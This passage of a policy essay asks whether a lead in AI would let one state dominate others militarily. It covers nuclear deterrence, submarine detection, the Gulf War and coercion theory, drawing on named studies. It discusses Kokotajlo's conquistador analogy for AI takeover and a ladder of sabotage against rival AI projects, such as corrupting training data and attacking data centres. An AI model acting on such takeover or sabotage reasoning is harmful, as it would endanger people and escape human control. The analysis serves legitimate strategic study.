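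His argument about better decisions comes from game theory. Opponents in a competitive setting learn to be unpredictable, so no plan works every time. Suppose an attacker can take one of two routes and the defender can guard only one. An attack on the open route always succeeds, and an attack on the guarded one succeeds with probability *w*. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker's chance of success is

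(1 + *w*)/2

whichever route it takes. With *w* at 0.1 this is 55%, and a perfect strategist can do no better than a fool.

Weisiger uses the German conquest of France in 1940 as an example. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but the attack would still have been risky. Weisiger adds that a newly deployed military AGI would probably have blind spots that enemies could find and exploit.

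The coin toss protects the defender only if the attacker can't see the result. An attacker with good enough sensors can take the open route, and better weapons raise *w*. At a *w* of 0.8, the chance of success is 90%. So the argument limits what an attacker can gain from clever planning, but it applies much less to new weapons and sensors.

Weisiger turns to those when he discusses speed. He grants that swarms of drones might overwhelm local defences and that constant monitoring might leave an army nowhere to hide. But in Ukraine each innovation has led to countermeasures, from targeted jamming to simple nets, and firepower is so heavy that no system survives for long. An army that relied on AI-driven machines would have to replace them constantly. The number it could keep in the field is roughly

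*N* = *P* × *τ*

where *P* is the number that factories deliver each day and *τ* is the average number of days that a machine survives. If 1,000 drones arrive each day and last ten days, the army has 10,000. Better software may raise *τ*, but a good countermeasure lowers it again, and *P* depends on factories and supply lines.

Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between advanced and backward armies, but to give an army with AGI a smaller advantage over an advanced army without it. Much of the benefit of speed would also come from AI well short of AGI, which rivals are more likely to have. These advantages would not protect the leading country from a rival's nuclear weapons or ensure that a conquered population accepted its rule.

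The evidence from Ukraine is limited here because both sides adapt at broadly similar speeds. If a leader could design and build an answer to each countermeasure in a week while its enemy needed six months, the enemy's countermeasures would nearly always come too late.

### Whether AI could remove the delays

Aschenbrenner's forecast of very rapid military progress assumes that AI will speed up the physical steps as well as the science. Pruet and colleagues consider faster science alone, imagining that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

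The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and a country that knew how to detect submarines would still need detectors across an ocean. But the example shows how slow procurement can help the leader. An AI lead is most dangerous where the attacker needs little new hardware and the defender needs a lot. A navy needs decades to replace its submarines, while a rival that finds a better way to interpret data from its existing sensors might need only weeks to use it.

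AI can shorten testing more when a computer can judge success. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the recent history of AI that deep learning will solve any problem for which success is measurable, given enough data and computing power. Engineers can measure an aircraft's drag or a missile's accuracy, and simulation can replace some of the trials. But measuring in advance how a weapon will perform against an enemy trying to defeat it requires assumptions about how that enemy will behave.

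If AI also made testing, production and training three times faster in the invented missile programme, the total time would fall from 6.4 years to 2.4. A leader that achieved this while its rival still took ten years would have a military advantage that lasted far longer than its original lead in AI. So the opposing case is sound if AI automates physical work, but weak if AI continues mainly to speed up research. The leader in AI won't necessarily lead in automated production, because a company can be ahead in models without owning any weapons factories.

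### Conquest with a small technological advantage

The argument that domination would be easy also draws on history, in which small groups have sometimes conquered enormous populations. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk that summarises his earlier essays, Kokotajlo uses such conquests to argue against a simple model of war in which an AI system or its owner would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

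An AI takeover might need only moderately better technology and cunning. Kokotajlo argues that three European conquerors succeeded without overwhelming technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. Francisco Pizarro kidnapped the Inca emperor and then conquered Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had captured the main strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving, and doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example, while the Incas had never met such an enemy.

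Critics replied that the conquests in the Americas succeeded mainly because of Old World diseases, above all smallpox. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help the Portuguese in this way in Asia. He also argued that even if disease cut the strength of indigenous American societies by 90%, the conquerors still beat forces vastly larger than their own. Matthew Barnett objected that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than 90%. Neither calculation fits Mexico well, because most of the population loss came in the decades after the conquest. However, smallpox did strike the Aztec capital during the war and killed an emperor.

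Local allies are a bigger problem for the idea that a tiny force won. The Tlaxcalans, long-standing enemies of the Aztecs, and other local peoples supplied Cortés with tens of thousands of fighters. Pizarro arrived in Peru just as a civil war between two claimants to the throne was ending. Kokotajlo counts the recruitment of allies as part of the Spaniards' skill, which is partly fair, but the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight. Some of the evidence for Spanish cunning also comes from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that their accounts recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike.

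Kokotajlo later read several histories of these conquests and kept his view. His cases refute the simple model, since the conquerors did not have more power than everyone else combined. They give less support to the idea that a small edge in technology and skill is enough alone. Political division made the conquests much easier, and an AI leader could exploit similar divisions today. Surprise also helped, but it would be harder to achieve against governments that follow AI closely and can use models only months behind the best.

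For centuries, European weapons gave Europeans little control over large territories outside the Americas. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority on land in Asia and Africa during the early modern period. They held ports and sea lanes, often because stronger local rulers tolerated them. The Portuguese empire in the Indian Ocean, for example, controlled trade at certain points but not the states inland.

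Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981), which Pruet and colleagues cite, explains how this changed in the nineteenth century. Quinine kept European soldiers alive in places where malaria had killed their predecessors, and steamships carried men and guns up rivers. Breech-loading rifles and later machine guns then made battles very one-sided. Better guns did little to help Europeans control the African interior until other inventions made it possible to get soldiers there and supply them. Similarly, an AI-designed weapon, however good, does little until an army can build and deliver it.

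Even then the better-armed side could lose a battle. At Isandlwana in January 1879, about 20,000 Zulu warriors, most of them armed with spears, overran a British camp whose defenders had modern rifles and artillery but had not fortified their position. The Zulus killed more than 1,300 of the roughly 1,800 defenders. The British returned with reinforcements and defeated the Zulu kingdom within six months.

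Ethiopia's victory over Italy at Adwa in 1896 had a more lasting effect, and Italy recognised Ethiopian independence the same year. The Zulu had exploited a mistake that the British could correct, but Emperor Menelik II had acquired large numbers of modern rifles and some artillery from European suppliers, so his much larger army was not far behind the Italians in weapons.

### The Gulf War of 1991

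Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the Gulf War, and the figures are as striking as he suggests. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports that 795,000 coalition troops destroyed an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand in less than six weeks and lost 240 of their own. (Aschenbrenner's figure of 292 includes deaths from causes other than enemy action.) The coalition's loss rate was fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The most accurate published forecast of casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

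Many American analysts concluded that precision weapons and better information had revolutionised war. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds that this view also influenced Chinese military documents, and says that analysts in both countries neglected the role of training.

Biddle, a military analyst, thinks technology explains the result of the 1991 Gulf War only in combination with a large difference in skill. Air power alone doesn't explain it, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing that preceded the ground war, and at least 600 of them fought back. Superior tanks don't fully explain it either, since US Marines with tanks from the 1960s lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its newest model. In training battles in the Mojave Desert, highly skilled American crews playing the enemy with simulated Soviet T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had,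 almost always beat units with the Army's newest tanks.

The number of serious mistakes they made set the Iraqis apart. Even the elite Republican Guard protected its tanks with loose piles of sand, which were visible from thousands of metres away and did not stop shells. Its outposts failed to warn of attacks. At the battle of 73 Easting, many Iraqi crews apparently mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters, leaving their tanks empty. Three American cavalry troops destroyed a brigade there, and lost one vehicle and one soldier to Iraqi fire.

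The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses reconstructed this battle in detail and simulated it on computers under different conditions. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi mistakes | US technology | US formation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | Full | Concentrated | 2 |
| No warning only | Full | Concentrated | 5 |
| Poor positions only | Full | Concentrated | About 2 |
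| Neither | Full | Concentrated | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights | Concentrated | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | Concentrated | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights or command of the air | Concentrated | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Full | Strung out | More than 25 |

The Americans would have lost nearly 50 more vehicles if the Iraqis had corrected both mistakes, but only three more if they had corrected one and almost none if they had corrected the other. Either mistake alone was enough for advanced weapons to exploit. With properly dug positions, the Iraqi tanks would have stayed hidden until the Americans came close, so thermal sights that could see through a sandstorm could not have detected them earlier, and with a warning, their crews would have been ready to fire.

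Daryl Press disputed this explanation, arguing that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough alone. He cited the battle of Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fought at close range and still lost badly. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) replies that the Iraqis there were hardly skilled. At least 76 T-72s scored only four to eleven hits in total at point-blank range, yet they still destroyed four of the supposedly invulnerable American tanks. Biddle also says that Press was explaining why the victory was one-sided, when the puzzle was why coalition losses were so much lower than even Israel's in its one-sided 1967 victory.

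Biddle's evidence is better on why the coalition lost so few people than on whether it would have beaten a more competent Iraqi army. His detailed simulations cover a single battle, and they replace the Iraqi army with an imaginary one that fights as well as the American army except for the mistakes he includes. He claims only that coalition casualties against a more competent Iraq would probably have reached or exceeded the pre-war forecasts, not that Iraq would have kept Kuwait. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence that an army with a large technological lead can crush one that makes serious mistakes, but not that it can defeat a skilled one with few casualties.

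AI could change both parts of Biddle's explanation. He allowed that weapons developed after 1991 might overturn his conclusions, and uncrewed weapons would turn much of a soldier's skill into software. A leader in AI might then be ahead in both skill and technology, the combination that produces almost bloodless victories in his simulations. But the weaker side could use AI too. The Iraqis' worst mistakes were elementary, and a commander could learn from a model several generations behind the best that he should dig his tanks into the ground and treat silence from an outpost as a sign of attack, but using the model would not ensure that his troops did so.

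## Nuclear retaliation and sabotage by rivals

A state whose AI gave it the best weapons in the world might still be unable to make a nuclear-armed rival obey. The rival could refuse, even if it could not win a war, as long as enough of its nuclear weapons would survive the leading state's attack for it to strike back. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed nuclear deterrence in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Winter-Levy says that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence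 over Russia on matters Russia cares enough about. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic resources and can't make it do much either.

A simple comparison shows what an AI lead would have to change. Let *V* be the value to the leader of getting its way, *D* the damage it would suffer from nuclear retaliation, and *p* the probability that pressing its demand leads to that retaliation. Pressing the demand makes sense only if

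*V* > *p* × *D*

If the leader thinks that losing several cities would be 10,000 times as bad as dropping the demand, a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing them is enough to deter it. Better tanks or a larger economy barely change that calculation. To change it, AI has to reduce the probability of nuclear retaliation or the damage it would do, which in practice means stopping the rival's weapons from reaching their targets.

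The ability to launch a second strike protects a government's vital interests better than its lesser ones. A government that used nuclear weapons over a tariff would probably be destroyed in return, so nobody would believe a threat to do so. The threat is far more believable when a government's survival or territory is at stake. A leader in AI might therefore still influence a nuclear rival on many lesser questions, but it would lack control over the ones the rival cares about most.

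A rival doesn't need a huge arsenal to retaliate. Britain and France built forces able to get through Moscow's missile defences but never tried to match Russia's number of weapons (Gottemoeller, 2021).

### Finding submarines

Lalwani lists three ways to prevent a second strike: destroy the weapons before launch, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles. She and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will make any of them reliable enough. Pimpale (2026) disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks the main obstacle has always been cost, and that AI could reduce the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

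Submarines are the hardest target. One can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could lose much of its own country. Seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the sea distorts it and shipping noise drowns it out. Stefanick (2025) reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide with one another.

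AI could combine weak signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and pick out patterns that human analysts miss. But a more sensitive detector tends to give more false alarms. Suppose a navy searches 500,000 patches of ocean for ten submarines, and its system wrongly flags one empty patch in a thousand. Each search then produces about 500 false alarms, which the navy has to investigate while the real submarines keep moving.

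In recent technical assessments, Sanchez (2026) and Stefanick both expect submarines to remain safe. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He argues that noise, jamming and decoys limit what any algorithm can extract from sensor data, and that new sensors are easier to use for protecting submarines close to home than for hunting them across an ocean. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines in nearby waters, known as bastions, protected by aircraft, ships and attack submarines.

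Stefanick also expects sensors and data processing to improve at a similar pace on both sides, which would not be true if one side had a large AI lead. But that lead wouldn't remove the noise from the ocean, so his first argument would still hold.

Pimpale proposes satellites that detect submarines' wakes by radar, and others that use lasers to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. Winter-Levy replies that such drones have little endurance, that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number, and that many would have to operate in waters where the rival could sabotage them. Sanchez's finding also counts against the satellites. Submarines look safe on present evidence, unless AI leads to a detection method that nobody has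 yet thought of.

Soviet submarines are a precedent for a temporary weakness in a nuclear deterrent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. Winter-Levy agrees that American tracking was better than most people realise, but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

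### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which drive between hiding places. AI seems better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and there are plenty of photographs of the launchers to train a system on.

The search is largely a race against time. If a satellite loses sight of a launcher that drives at speed *v*, then after a time *t* the launcher could be anywhere within an area of

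π(*v* × *t*)²

A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 1,260 km² half an hour after it was last seen, but within only 13 km² after three minutes. In most published models, the attacker bombards the whole search area with nuclear warheads, so more frequent sightings could greatly reduce the number it needs. The defender can enlarge the area by driving its launchers faster, since doubling their speed quadruples it, although having to stay on roads reduces it.

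Other defences are also cheap. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and decoy vehicles that move like real launchers. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help armies deceive each other more than it helps them see, which would preserve deterrence.

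Pimpale's best argument is that a surprise attacker would not have to search for Russia's and China's mobile launchers, because both countries keep them in known garrisons in peacetime. The attacker would only have to find the few submarines at sea. This would be a serious weakness for a rival that did not expect an attack. A rival that feared one could send out more launchers and submarines, but this would increase the risk of accidents.

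### Warning systems and command links

Missile silos can't be hidden, but a government can fire the missiles in them before an incoming attack lands. Pimpale thinks an attacker could prevent this by launching missiles from submarines near the coast, because they would arrive in under ten minutes and leaders need at least fifteen to assess the warning and give an order. He doubts that AI could hack the warning systems outright, but thinks it could confuse them or make officers distrust what they see. The obvious countermeasure is to give commanders authority to fire sooner, which makes an accidental war more likely.

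The links that carry orders are harder to assess. The American command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. AI might help an attacker track the mobile command posts, but it would help little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which might survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly make a difference through hacking, chiefly by delaying retaliation while other weapons strike. But the attacker would need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time. It couldn't test its malware on the real system without appearing to start a war, so it would have to practise on a model of a network whose details are secret.

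Cutting the links between leaders and their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines each carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### Stopping the missiles

Long-range missiles between the United States and Russia or China take about half an hour to arrive and travel at roughly 20 times the speed of sound. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. An older figure, in Air University's *COTS and Space-Based Missile Defense*, is 58%, which means firing four interceptors at each missile to reach 97%, because

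1 − 0.42⁴ ≈ 0.97

At that rate, 44 interceptors could deal with 11 missiles. AI could help predict a missile's path and distinguish warheads from decoys. But it would need reliable data about the decoys, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals have strong reasons to hide that data or falsify it during missile tests.

Pimpale proposes building perhaps 100,000 cheap interceptors and stationing them in space. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so defence costs more than attack. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, defence would be cheaper.

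That would be a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale's evidence supports a much smaller one. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. He rightly adds that the real saving could be larger, because the price of components also includes engineering work and military contractors have more paperwork to automate. But a hundredfold reduction would also require AI to make manufacturing far cheaper.

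A perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a port.

### How much could get through

Suppose a rival has 100 warheads that would survive a first strike, and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one arrives is

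1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

The assumption that each warhead's outcome is independent is probably false. If a new kind of decoy fooled the leader's software once, it might do so every time, and all 100 warheads could get through. Correlation could also help the leader, since a single successful attack on the rival's command network might stop every launch. In the extreme case, the leader stops either all the warheads or none. A 99% chance of success then leaves only a 1% risk of retaliation, but all 100 warheads would arrive. The average number that arrive is still one, the same as if the outcomes were independent.

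The leader couldn't be sure of its own estimate of whether a disarming strike would work, because nobody can rehearse one. Even if its models gave a 99.99% chance of stopping each warhead, a one-in-ten chance that the rival had a countermeasure missing from the models would put the real risk of a warhead getting through above 10%.

Experts disagree about how much a country gains by destroying most of a rival's nuclear weapons. Many academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that destroying the rest would matter little. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could give the leading country more influence without making it safe, because a country that expects to lose less can make more believable threats. Pimpale adds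 that accurate, low-yield warheads might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which would make a first strike easier for a government to consider. But governments can show restraint even when they have a large advantage, as the United States did from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

The leader would also need time to build the necessary forces. Pimpale estimates two to five years once a country had a sufficient AI lead, which is several times longer than the current American lead over China. The rival would see much of the construction, since nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise some satellites. Winter-Levy worries more about software, because if the leader suddenly got much better at interpreting data it already collected, the rival might not know that its submarines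 or launchers had become easier to find.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival that expects to lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack has a reason to act before that happens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country a monopoly on power, and that the expectation of sabotage will deter such projects. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rivals have reason to fear such a project because its owner might use a superintelligence to dominate others or might lose control of it.

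"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly serious actions that a state could take against a rival developing advanced AI. The state would start by spying on the rival's AI company, perhaps through its staff's phones or workplace messages. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs often fail without sabotage, so the victim might not realise that anyone had interfered. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

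Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could not prevent all sabotage by rivals. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Putting one underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage has to come before the leader's project succeeds, so the rival needs to know how far along it is. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not a better algorithm, and the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. If progress speeds up sharply near the end, the rival might have only weeks to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, perhaps by AI systems that check a facility and report only whether it is following the rules. This could work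 if the leader accepts inspectors early. Spying is a less reliable substitute, because a leader that expects sabotage will improve its security. A rival that can get into a laboratory might also prefer to steal the model, which would narrow the gap without destroying anything.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in many small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services and to make the ladder of responses widely understood, but the ladder doesn't specify when a government should respond. An agreed limit, for example on how far AI may automate AI research, would be a clearer trigger, though inspectors would still have to measure compliance.

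The most serious objection is the risk of escalation, because the leader might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing better cyberweapons, so that rivals don't need missiles, and building data centres far from cities. They also want to keep large numbers of AI chips away from extremist groups and reckless governments, since deterrence depends on rational opponents. These measures would help limit the damage, but they can't guarantee that the leader will show restraint. Secret sabotage, which is the safest kind, also deters nobody until the victim discovers it.

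Sabotage may also achieve too little. If an attack delays a leader that is eight months ahead by three months, the leader is still five months ahead and more careful. To stop the United States, a rival would have to disable several companies. If it had an 80% chance of stopping each of five independent projects, it would stop all five only about a third of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues have shown that rivals could make a bid for dominance slower and more dangerous, but their stronger claim, that a state must assume its project will be disabled, is much less certain.

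### How the belief in dominance invites attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an AI race also imply that racing could provoke a war. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might go to war to stop it. The paper considers three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. Rivals might not realise what is at stake, but this contradicts the assumption that governments understand it. The leader might keep the project secret, but this is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but this requires a close race, in which the leader can't count on victory.

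They accept that all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the rival as losing the race. But the rival might attack data centres and chip factories with hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the conflict would not escalate. The rival would have to strike before the superintelligence existed. If it could still deter the leader afterwards, the superintelligence would not have given the leader a decisive advantage.

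Nuclear retaliation and sabotage are therefore partly substitutes as protection for a rival. A rival that trusts its submarines to be able to retaliate has less reason to attack a data centre. The risk of such an attack is greatest when a government thinks, rightly or wrongly, that its submarines will soon be useless. Katzke and Futerman don't try to show that superintelligence would be decisive. Their argument requires only that a rival believe it would be, since that belief is enough to provoke an attack. For the same reason, Lalwani advises governments to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon.

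Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both would prefer that nobody raced, and each races only if it expects the other to. For example, suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. If *q* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is better when

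4*q* + (1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* > ½

With these invented values, a state should hold back if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections could raise *q* above that level. Katzke and Futerman expect them to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Their view seems optimistic while companies train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips that run their commercial services.

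## Why stronger states often fail to make weaker ones comply

A nuclear-armed rival can defy an AI leader because it can retaliate. But countries without nuclear weapons also defy much stronger states. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, cites a review by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin of 15 prominent American attempts to coerce other governments. Art and Cronin found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. Slobodan Milošević ignored a demand to withdraw Serbian troops from Kosovo in 1999, and Saddam Hussein refused American demands before both Gulf Wars, though neither could hope to defeat the United States. Weaker states might also refuse the demands of an AI leader with overwhelming weapons.

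### The target's choice

A government that receives a threat has to compare the cost of giving in with the cost of refusing. Let *c* be the immediate cost of the concession, and *f* the expected cost of later demands that the concession would invite. Let *p* be the probability that the challenger punishes a refusal, and *h* the harm that the punishment would do. Complying makes sense when

*c* + *f* < *p* × *h*

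Suppose a target would lose 20 by conceding, and refusing brings a 40% chance of losing 100. The expected loss from refusing is 40, so the target should concede. If conceding would also invite further demands that take another 30, the target would lose 50 by giving in and should resist, even though the challenger is just as strong as before.

The challenger might also punish a target that has complied. If *g* is the probability of that, complying makes sense when

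*c* + *f* < (*p* − *g*) × *h*

A threat works only to the extent that compliance makes the target safer. Suppose an attack would do the target 100 units of harm, and the challenger has a 40% chance of attacking if the target refuses and no chance if it complies. Compliance reduces the expected harm by 40 units, so the target should give up something worth 20. If the challenger becomes much stronger and those chances rise to 90% and 80%, compliance reduces the expected harm by only 10 units. The target should then refuse the same demand, even if it expects no later ones.

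These numbers are invented, and real governments can't measure any of the quantities well. But the formula separates several reasons for defiance that more military power doesn't remove, and some that it strengthens.

### Fear of the next demand

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes many failed threats to the target's concern for its reputation. A small state that gives in shows the challenger that threats work on it. The challenger can compensate the target by demanding less or offering something in return. Sechser argues that strong states are more likely to underestimate how much compensation the target needs, so their strength can make their threats less effective.

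Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, also models how much a challenger will demand. The two sides dispute something worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If the target refuses the demand, they fight a war that the challenger wins with probability *P*, and the winner takes everything. War costs the challenger *k* and the target *t*. The target can therefore expect 1 − *P* − *t* from fighting, and will accept any demand up to

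*P* + *t*

A challenger that knew *t* would ask for exactly this amount and always get it. A stronger challenger would ask for more but would not succeed more often.

Threats fail in the model because the challenger doesn't know how costly the target would find a war. Suppose a war would cost a tough target *t*₁ and a weak target the larger amount *t*₂. The challenger can make a safe demand of *P* + *t*₁, which both would accept, or a risky demand of *P* + *t*₂, which only a weak target would accept. The risky demand is better for the challenger if the probability that the target is tough is below

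(*t*₂ − *t*₁) / (*k* + *t*₂)

A stronger challenger can do more damage in a war and suffers less itself. The following invented figures compare two challengers.

| | Weaker challenger | Stronger challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| War's cost to the challenger | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| War's cost to a tough target | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| War's cost to a weak target | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Safe demand | 0.6 | 0.75 |
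| Risky demand | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The risky demand pays if the chance of a tough target is below | 33% | 43% |

If the chance of a tough target is 40%, the weaker challenger makes the safe demand and always gets 0.6. Because the other challenger is stronger, it demands 0.9 and fails 40% of the time, but it still gains more, an average of 0.76 including the wars.

In a second version of the model, another dispute may follow the first. This gives a weak target a reason to behave like a tough one, because fighting now can lead the challenger to demand less later. If the second dispute is worth δ at the time of the first, a weak target will refuse anything above *P* + *t*₂ − δ(*t*₂ − *t*₁). With the stronger challenger in the table, the most that a weak target will accept falls from 0.9 to 0.825 if δ is 0.5, and to 0.75, the same as for a tough target, if δ is 1.

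Sechser's main example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border further from Leningrad. His negotiators spent months trying to find out what the Finns would accept. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more land than Stalin had originally demanded, but it remained independent, and the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

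Resisting doesn't always protect a state from further demands. Treisman (2004) points out that fighting one challenger uses up resources a state may need to deter others, so even a determined state may sensibly give in to one challenger so that it can deter the rest. A country that faced demands from both an AI leader and a hostile neighbour might therefore yield to the leader, especially if it expected the leader's protection in return.

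### Why a strong state's promises are hard to believe

Cebul and colleagues think American coercion usually suffers from a lack of believable promises rather than a lack of believable threats. A strong state can fight again at little risk, so it has more to gain from coming back with another demand. Extra power therefore makes its threats more believable and its promises less so. Whether it makes a target more likely to comply depends on which effect is larger, which their theory does not predict.

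They also disagree with Sechser about why the target resists. He says it hopes resistance will discourage later demands, whereas they say it may expect intolerable demands whatever it does and so see no reason to give up what it still has.

Iraq before the 2003 invasion fits this second account. The Bush administration demanded that Saddam Hussein disarm but would not promise to leave him in power if he did. After the first Gulf War, his minister Tariq Aziz had complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack, whether or not it complied. In the formula, *p* and *g* were both high, so Saddam had little reason to comply despite the enormous harm the United States could do.

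Libya shows that a promise can help persuade a weaker state to disarm but may not last. In 2003, before dismantling his nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly asked for and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States and its allies intervened against him in a civil war, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

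Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in a March 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent read about an imaginary future dispute in which China made demands of the United States. The researchers randomly varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. When China was more powerful, respondents found its threats more believable but its promises less believable. Past restraint made its promises more believable. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its promises were believable. Because of the random variation, the survey is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of historical cases, but ordinary citizens reading about an imaginary crisis may not reason as a government does in a real one.

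The remedy, then, is for a strong state to build a record of leaving compliant states alone. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, took no land from Austria after defeating it in 1866, and later used treaties to reassure Germany's neighbours. Cebul and colleagues credit this policy with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for decades. But a state builds such a record slowly, and one broken promise can destroy it.

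### Unequal stakes

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that the weaker side in a very unequal war usually has more at stake. A small country invaded by a great power may be fighting for its existence, whereas the great power's survival is not in doubt. The weaker side only has to keep fighting until the invader's public and politicians decide that the war isn't worth continuing, which doesn't require destroying the invading army.

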